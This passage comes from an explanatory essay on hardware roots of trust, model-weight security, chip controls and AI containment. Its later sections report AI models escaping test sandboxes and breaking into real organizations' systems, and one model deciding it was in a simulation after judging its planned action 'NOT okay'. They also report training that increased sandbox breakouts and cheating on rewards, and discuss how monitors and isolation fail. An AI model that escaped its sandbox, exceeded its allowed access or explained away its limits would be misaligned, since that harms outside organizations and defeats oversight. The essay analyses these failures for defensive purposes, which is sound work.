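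Replacing a key won't help if the attacker can steal the new one the same way. The owner also has to repair the flaw, as Intel did after Foreshadow, or move the key to a machine without the flaw. Customers have to reject the old key and the old software, or an attacker can keep using them, as the forgotten Secure Boot programs showed.

If the owner can replace the key that serves as the root of trust, recovering from its theft is easier, but an attacker may find a way to replace it too. Boot Guard's permanently fused hash prevents either of them from replacing the key. A chip could instead store the hashes of several keys and let the manufacturer permanently retire one, but it would have only as many replacements as its designers planned for.

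Faults in the chip itself are the hardest to repair. Microcode can change how a processor carries out some instructions or turn off an optional feature, but it can't add wires or storage, such as a counter for every row of memory. Ge and colleagues noted that Intel had added a way to clear some of its predictors through microcode, but they thought similar flaws might be impossible to fix on existing Arm processors, which don't carry out instructions through microcode. When a flaw can't be fixed, the owner may have to accept a slower workaround, stop sharing the machine or replace the chip.

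Recovery also depends on noticing the attack. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed systems that reliably record a break-in instead of preventing it, much as a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet forces a thief to leave visible damage. They observed that computers rarely used this approach because a clever attacker could undo the damage and alter the records. DDRop is a recent example of the problem because it restores the original encrypted data.

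### When raising the cost is enough

A defense that an attacker can break may still be worth having. Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea the work factor, and described it as comparing the effort needed to get past a defense with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in less than half a second.

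They warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Possible passwords are easy to count, but it is hard to estimate how long an attacker will need to find a programming error or wait for a useful hardware fault. Rowhammer made the second estimate even less reliable, because attackers can now cause faults instead of waiting for them.

It matters whether an attacker pays the cost once or for every victim. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and $100 to use. For *n* victims, the average cost of each is

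$1,000,000 / *n* + $100.

If an attack costs $1,000,000 to develop and $100 per victim to carry out, attacking one victim costs $1,000,100, while attacking 10,000 costs $200 each. A defense that makes an attack harder to invent may discourage someone with a single target but do little against a criminal group with thousands. Once someone publishes a working method, later attackers may avoid most of the development cost, as the maker of BlackLotus apparently did. Rowhammer is harder to reuse because the cells that flip differ from one memory chip to another.

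The cost of an attack can also fall quickly, as it has for attacks on the memory bus. A defense chosen for its work factor therefore needs regular review, especially if it protects data that must stay secret for decades.

Delay is most useful when someone is watching and can respond. With error correction on, for example, an attacker using GPUThor would have stopped the GPU's work nearly 100 times before taking over the computer. An owner who investigated the first few failures could remove the attacker in time. The delay offers no protection if the attacker owns the machine, because there may be nobody else to see the errors.

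## Which protections for advanced AI rest on these layers?

Several plans for securing advanced AI depend on processors, enclaves and isolated machines to stop thieves from copying a trained model, to keep users' data from the company that runs the model, and to enforce rules on AI chips. Companies already sell and use confidential computing for AI, but the strictest data-center designs and off-switches are still proposals.

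### Guarding model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the owner can't take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. The report identified 38 ways to attack them, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

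RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 should withstand only amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the organization a priority target.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March, sets out what level 5 would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

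The draft would put a company's most sensitive AI development on a network isolated from all outside networks. The weights would stay on that network in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines in a single building rather than enclaves inside a processor. Only tested and signed code could run in these enclaves, but researchers could try out new code elsewhere on the network. At least two authorized people would have to be present in the network's secure areas.

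The draft also sets requirements for accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Many of these requirements address weaknesses that researchers have exploited in other hardware.

| Requirement for the accelerator | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself which of its memory the host can reach | A compromised host reading the weights |
| It encrypts data sent to other accelerators | Someone recording the data on the wires |
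| It resists or detects tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Physical attacks on the chip and its memory |
| It keeps its keys where the host can't reach them | Theft of the keys used for attestation |
| It runs only signed firmware and signed programs | Malicious code turning off the other protections |

Current accelerators don't meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave on the main processor to isolate their memory, and TEE.fail exploited this kind of dependence. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which a level 5 attacker would consider. An accelerator that controlled its own memory would still need that memory to store page tables reliably, and GPUThor corrupted a page table on a workstation card even with error correction on.

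AI companies can't add these features to chips they already own. The draft advises them to approach chip makers years in advance and lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### A cap on outgoing data

One of the draft's requirements would work even if an attacker controlled the software inside a Weight Enclave. Hardware at the boundary would limit how fast data could leave. At *R* bytes per second, removing *W* bytes takes at least

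*W* / *R* seconds.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total. A thief copying them through a link limited to 100 kilobytes per second would need about 231 days, even using the whole link. The same link could carry roughly 50 pages of text per second for legitimate users.

This is close to what Lampson proposed in 1973 for channels that are impractical to close. It works only if the machines inside can't change the limiter's settings and no other route out is faster. The draft therefore also calls for radio shielding and separate power conditioning.

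The cap protects weights because they are large. It wouldn't help if a thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, because a 32-byte encryption key could leave in a fraction of a second. Valuable research ideas can be short too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends limiting how many places store a complete idea and how many people can see it. It warns that protecting ideas against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive staff vetting, at major cost to the organization.

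Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, but under the draft's cap, any transfer too large for the link would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough.

The draft is meant to let companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It comes from a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, whose page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice at AI companies falls short of that level.

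### RAND's design for running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses an easier problem. The data centers it describes would only do inference, which means running models that are already trained. Their software could stay fixed because they would not need to support researchers who constantly change the code.

The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions and uses one-way links called data diodes. It also calls for formal verification of the protocols that pass data between partitions.

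A data center that answers questions must both receive and send data, so one-way links can't rule out leaks by themselves. It also needs a way to ensure that each outgoing message contains an answer and not part of the weights. Verified protocols can help, but as with seL4, the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other uses. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices, including accepting delays in service and keeping very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside".

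According to RAND, such a center could be built today with proven technologies. It is still a plan, though, as the next steps RAND recommends are detailed design and prototyping.

### Releasing secrets only to attested hardware

Confidential computing for AI uses enclaves to protect the user's data and the model's weights. A white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic treats these as separate aspects of "confidential inference". Irregular notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended confidential computing for security levels 4 and 5 when it is available.

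AI companies usually keep their weights secret by running models on servers they control, so customers have to send their data there. A reference architecture from Nvidia would let customers run the model on their own machines. The AI company delivers encrypted weights, and a key-release service sends the decryption key only if the attestation reports for the protected virtual machine and the graphics processor pass its checks.

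The customer should never be able to read the weights, and the AI company should never see the customer's data. Nvidia's document describes a design with two sample implementations, not a particular customer's system.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service already in use, runs AI features such as summaries of unread messages. A user's phone checks an attestation report before sending it any messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, listed three kinds of attacker in its 2025 description of the service: insiders with access to its infrastructure, suppliers with access to components, and malicious users targeting other people.

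Meta's threat model includes its own staff, but the makers of commercial processors exclude physical attacks by anyone from theirs. Meta therefore has to rely on guards and procedures to keep insiders from physically tampering with the servers.

Guards can't do this for an AI company that uses Nvidia's design, because the customer owns the building. A customer who wanted to steal the weights would have the control of the host and the physical access that attacks on the memory bus require. If the key-release service accepted a forged report, the AI company could block later requests but could not recover the weights. The design is safer with customers who have a contract and a reputation to lose than with customers the AI company has reason to distrust.

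Buyers may not realize how much depends on this. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which Intel and AMD do not promise.

### Rules built into chips

Some researchers want AI chips to help enforce laws and international agreements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to do this. A chip could sign a record of how much computing it has done, limit how many other chips it connects to, help a regulator check its location, or stop working without a current license. Regulators could focus on a small number of products because only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips.

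These mechanisms have to restrain the chip's owner, who may be able to study and modify the chip in private for years. O'Gara and colleagues write that robust protection against tampering "will be essential", including against physical attacks and possibly against states, and list it among the problems that still need research.

How many chips an owner would have to tamper with depends on the rule. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a limit on connections between chips might fail if someone compromised only a few and used them to link separate groups. But an owner would have to defeat a license check on every chip they wanted to use.

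They also warn that governments could use badly designed mechanisms for surveillance, and that companies might have to expose trade secrets. Their proposed remedy combines technical privacy protections with rules about who may see the information and what they may do with it.

### Location checks and US law

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

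A location check can use the time a chip takes to reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fiber within 10 milliseconds can be at most

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometers away.

Busy networks and indirect routes can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Several servers can narrow down the location. The method depends on the private key never having left the chip, because otherwise another machine could sign the reply.

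The Chip Security Act would require checks of some kind on exported AI chips. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in their annual defense bill. It was still under negotiation in mid-November, so US law did not yet require location checks. Rehman expected the final text of the defense bill in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

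The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It also lets the department accept periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company could move evidence before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for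 comment.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, already uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but those chips are in Alphabet's own data centers, where the owner has no reason to falsify the result.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could give attackers new ways into the systems that use these chips. Any new code that handles outside messages does carry that risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already report data such as temperature and power use, so a location check would need little technical change. It also says checks based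 on reply times would not enable government surveillance.

According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill would have the Commerce Department study tamper prevention for up to a year and then decide whether to require more.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A licensing system could run in a chip's existing firmware. James Petrie, who had proposed such a system, later warned that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore suggested building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Every block would control some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work like this:

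1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The owner sends this number to the licensing authority, which returns a license signed for that number only.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The chip turns itself off unless it keeps receiving licenses, so the authority doesn't have to find it or send it a signal. Each block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

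Petrie estimated that a block would need about 40,000 transistors. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as Nvidia's H100, 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

The large number of blocks makes the attacker's task harder. One flawed program among 1,500 could be enough to defeat Secure Boot, but here the attacker has to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker could safely disable any one block 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

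That calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A design flaw shared by all the blocks could defeat them together, and so could theft of the authority's signing key. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block in each chip and requiring several organizations to cooperate before anyone can use the key.

Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. Nobody has yet built a chip with these blocks and let attackers try to defeat it.

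Chip designers would have to agree to include the blocks, and chips with the blocks would take years to replace older chips. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work. The random numbers have to leave the data center, which Petrie concedes may worry operators whose data centers have no outside connection.

A government that controlled the key used to issue licenses could withhold them, shutting down a rival's hospitals and laboratories along with its weapons research. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently. Sharing control of the key among several organizations would reduce the risk of abuse, but Petrie's paper leaves open who should decide when a chip may run.

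### Verifying agreements between rivals

Choosing a root of trust is harder when rival countries want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a cloud company might verify how customers use chips within one country, but there may be no organization that every country trusts to do this. Each side could suspect the other of hiding something in a chip it had designed or made.

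*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. Checking how data centers develop and use AI could be possible within a few years, but would take a serious effort to build and install special equipment.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes equipment that would not require the two sides to trust the same processor. Passive splitters would copy the light in a data center's optical cables, and a separate facility would use records of this traffic to check whether the owner had followed the rules. An owner might try to secretly send out the results of undeclared work through the tapped cables, for example by varying the timing of messages, so the design includes a gateway that removes such covert channels.

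Inspectors can examine a glass splitter more easily than a chip with 80 billion transistors. They would still have to make sure that the owner had not connected a cable without a splitter.

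## How far do the lessons carry over to the control of advanced AI?

Weight security and chip rules restrain people who might steal a model or misuse a chip. AI companies also have to restrain the models themselves, which can run programs and use networks, and which perform many operations during training that nobody reviews individually. The companies have borrowed defense in depth from computer security, using several safeguards so that one may still work if another fails.

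A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. The 2026 edition illustrated the idea with slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reported that the 2026 edition concluded society would also need better detection tools and stronger institutions.

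### The layers around a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out one company's safeguards. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists its four layers:

- Alignment is training that makes the model behave as its developers intend.
- Security and isolation limit which files, tools and networks the model can reach.
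- Blocking safeguards include classifiers, programs that judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response find unusual behavior so that people can investigate and intervene.

Most of these are layers in a looser sense than a kernel or hypervisor. Alignment is in the model's own weights, and a classifier works alongside the model. Only isolation is strictly beneath the model, because it should set limits that the model cannot change.

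OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

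OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without live internet access. A sandbox, or isolated computing environment, limits the models' permissions. The work runs in virtual machines, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to get through these barriers.

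OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the infrastructure briefly stores each permission to run before checking it again. If Control Room breaks down, the research models stop.

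### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations.

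Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude did have internet access. It used basic techniques to get into real organizations' systems. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

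Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported that the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a configuration error in the test software kept the task running. The model then found a way onto the internet and entered a machine it mistook for part of the exercise.

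In all four incidents, Anthropic had removed the blocking safeguards that its released models have, because the tests measure what the underlying model can do. Containment therefore depended mostly on isolation.

### A halt needs a reason

A hypervisor can suspend a guest without interpreting what the guest is doing. Control Room can similarly stop a model's job, but it faces a version of the semantic gap because it cannot determine whether the model is solving a mathematics problem or preparing an attack.

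On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours. With a delay that long, it hardly matters whether the halt itself takes 35 seconds or is instant.

OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet. This rule is a good reply to the claim that a lower layer has too little context, because it applies to harmless and dangerous models alike, and nobody has to judge a model's intent to enforce it. But the company can use such a rule only where it is willing to forbid a whole kind of activity. The models its employees use need the internet, internal messages and source code for ordinary work, and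 the same connection could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one.

The gap may also be narrower for AI than it was for hypervisors. A hypervisor has to reconstruct files from disk blocks, while a monitor can often read a model's reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down that it intends to cheat.

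That advantage depends on how companies train their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Even candid reasoning may not make a model's intent clear. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A monitor that looked only for a wish to cause harm could have missed this.

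Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a widened search for incidents that combined a crude check with a more discerning one. The first check scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that this check flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

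### Two safeguards on one foundation

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes defense in depth this way: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Redundancy helps most when the safeguards fail for separate reasons. If a sandbox and a monitor depend on the same kernel, an attacker who controls that kernel may be able to both open the sandbox and falsify the monitor's records.

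Let *s* be the probability that the shared base fails and takes both safeguards with it. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that each safeguard fails separately while the base is sound. The probability that both fail is

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*ab*.

If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and the base fails 1 time in 500, then

*P* = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021,

or about 1 in 476. Someone who forgot about the base would have calculated 1 in 10,000. Better safeguards barely improve the result:

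| Change to the system | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 476 |
| Make both safeguards ten times more reliable | About 1 in 500 |
| Add a third safeguard that also fails 1 time in 100 | About 1 in 500 |
| Make the base ten times more reliable | About 1 in 3,300 |

The shared base can be an organization or a service as well as a chip. The same partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that should have been separate exchanged messages through an internal service they all used, and that service also gave them a route to the internet. Monitoring could have the same problem, because Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models and might overlook the same things they did. There is no evidence that this happened in Anthropic's search, but an outside reviewer with different tools would be a useful check.

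Nobody has published a measured value of *s* for an AI company, which limits what the calculation proves. If the base failed only once in a million, the chance of joint failure would be about 1 in 9,900, and the shared base would hardly matter. Confirmed hardware attacks are scarce, which is limited evidence that *s* is small for the processor and memory, but this isn't evidence about test networks that people set up by hand.

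Designers can also make the base fail safely. Control Room, for example, is a shared component, but the models stop if it breaks down. If nine out of ten failures of the base stopped the work, only the tenth would count toward *s*, which is as good as making the base ten times more reliable. This helps more with crashes and outages than with attackers who change the base without causing an error, as Fabricked did to the memory protection on AMD servers. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

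### What the security plan left out

Anthropic had begun a major security effort before the July disclosures. From early April 2026, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic wrote in August, adding that this was especially true of those run by third parties.

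A test environment with fictional companies and no customer data seemed low-risk because it held nothing worth stealing. That reasoning accounts for the harm an intruder could do to the environment, but not the harm a model could do from inside it. Intel and AMD had at least announced that their enclave protections did not cover physical attacks. Anthropic appears to have overlooked the harm a model could do, so nobody else knew to cover it.

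A threat model should still exclude some attacks, because security staff have limited time. A company that spent that time on memory-bus attacks might have had nobody left to check its test networks. Writing down the exclusions can also be useful, because it shows which risks someone else has to handle, for example by guarding the building.

For AI, though, a reasonable exclusion can go out of date with the next model. CADE noted the 2026 safety report's finding that pre-release tests do not always predict how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training of frontier models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, the evidence-based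 arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Even an imperfect safety case would give reviewers a list of assumptions to challenge.

### When expertise stops being scarce

Some lower-layer attacks are rare partly because few people know how to carry them out. This is a form of work factor, and AI may reduce it. AI did much of the reasoning in Yibelo's research on PwnEscape, under human direction. In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without instructions to target them.

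The newest evidence comes from a joint statement on December 5, in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

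The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether the findings affect any of the signatures used in Secure Boot, attestation or proposed chip licenses. The statement still weakens a common reason for trusting a defense, namely that experts have studied it for years without publishing a way to break it. Two companies reached such findings separately, and they warned that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

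Defenders can use the same models, and in this case they seem to have had a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when AI can give defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, since it offers AI for cyber defense. But the AI-assisted proof of the xv6 kernel suggests that defenders can now do work that used to be too expensive.

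Defenders' advantage depends on how quickly they can repair the flaws they find. Flaws in chips already in use can be impossible to repair, so discovering more of them could help attackers for years, even if defenders discover them first. Lack of expertise is also only one obstacle for attackers, since an attack on the memory bus still requires physical access to the server.

### A model's dispositions are part of the defense

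Anderson designed the reference monitor to work even if every program was hostile. A cloud company can't train its customers' virtual machines to stop when they reach someone else's data. AI companies do try to make the program cooperative, which is the most important difference between the two fields.

The July incidents suggest that training may sometimes provide this kind of protection. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

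Anthropic also tested how training can make a model more dangerous. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have cheated, to earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. During a freeze of roughly a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its regular training environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Fixing these problems may prevent some escape attempts that the lower layers would otherwise have to stop.

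Still, good training is not a boundary in Anderson's sense, because nobody can yet test a model's dispositions completely. Like the compiler in Thompson's lecture, training finishes before the model is in use, and people who examine the result may not find everything it put there. Companies therefore have reason to keep the lower layers even for a model that seems well behaved.

### Persuasion and ordinary mistakes

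A page table applies the same rule to every request, but a convincing argument may persuade an employee to grant an exception. Computer security has long had this problem, as phishing emails show. It could be worse with AI, because employees talk to the models they supervise and depend on them for information. Requiring two people to approve an exception helps if they judge the case separately. But if both rely on the same summary, an error in it can mislead them both, so the formula for joint failure with a shared foundation applies to them too.

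People also make mistakes without any persuasion. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The test incidents support the view that ordinary mistakes deserve more attention than exotic attacks. The internet connection was already open, so Claude did not have to defeat a hypervisor or flip a bit in memory, and stronger enclaves would have made no difference. A lack of expertise does not explain the error, since Irregular's chief executive had helped write RAND's report on protecting model weights. OpenAI's September incident also began with a misconfiguration. Its July incident is the exception because it involved an unknown flaw, though that flaw was in software and not in a chip.

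These few cases all left searchable records. An attack through the hardware might not, so the incidents are better evidence of what to fix first than of what can be ignored. The incidents also had more than one cause. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

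Many of the remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, while the claim about access would be false.
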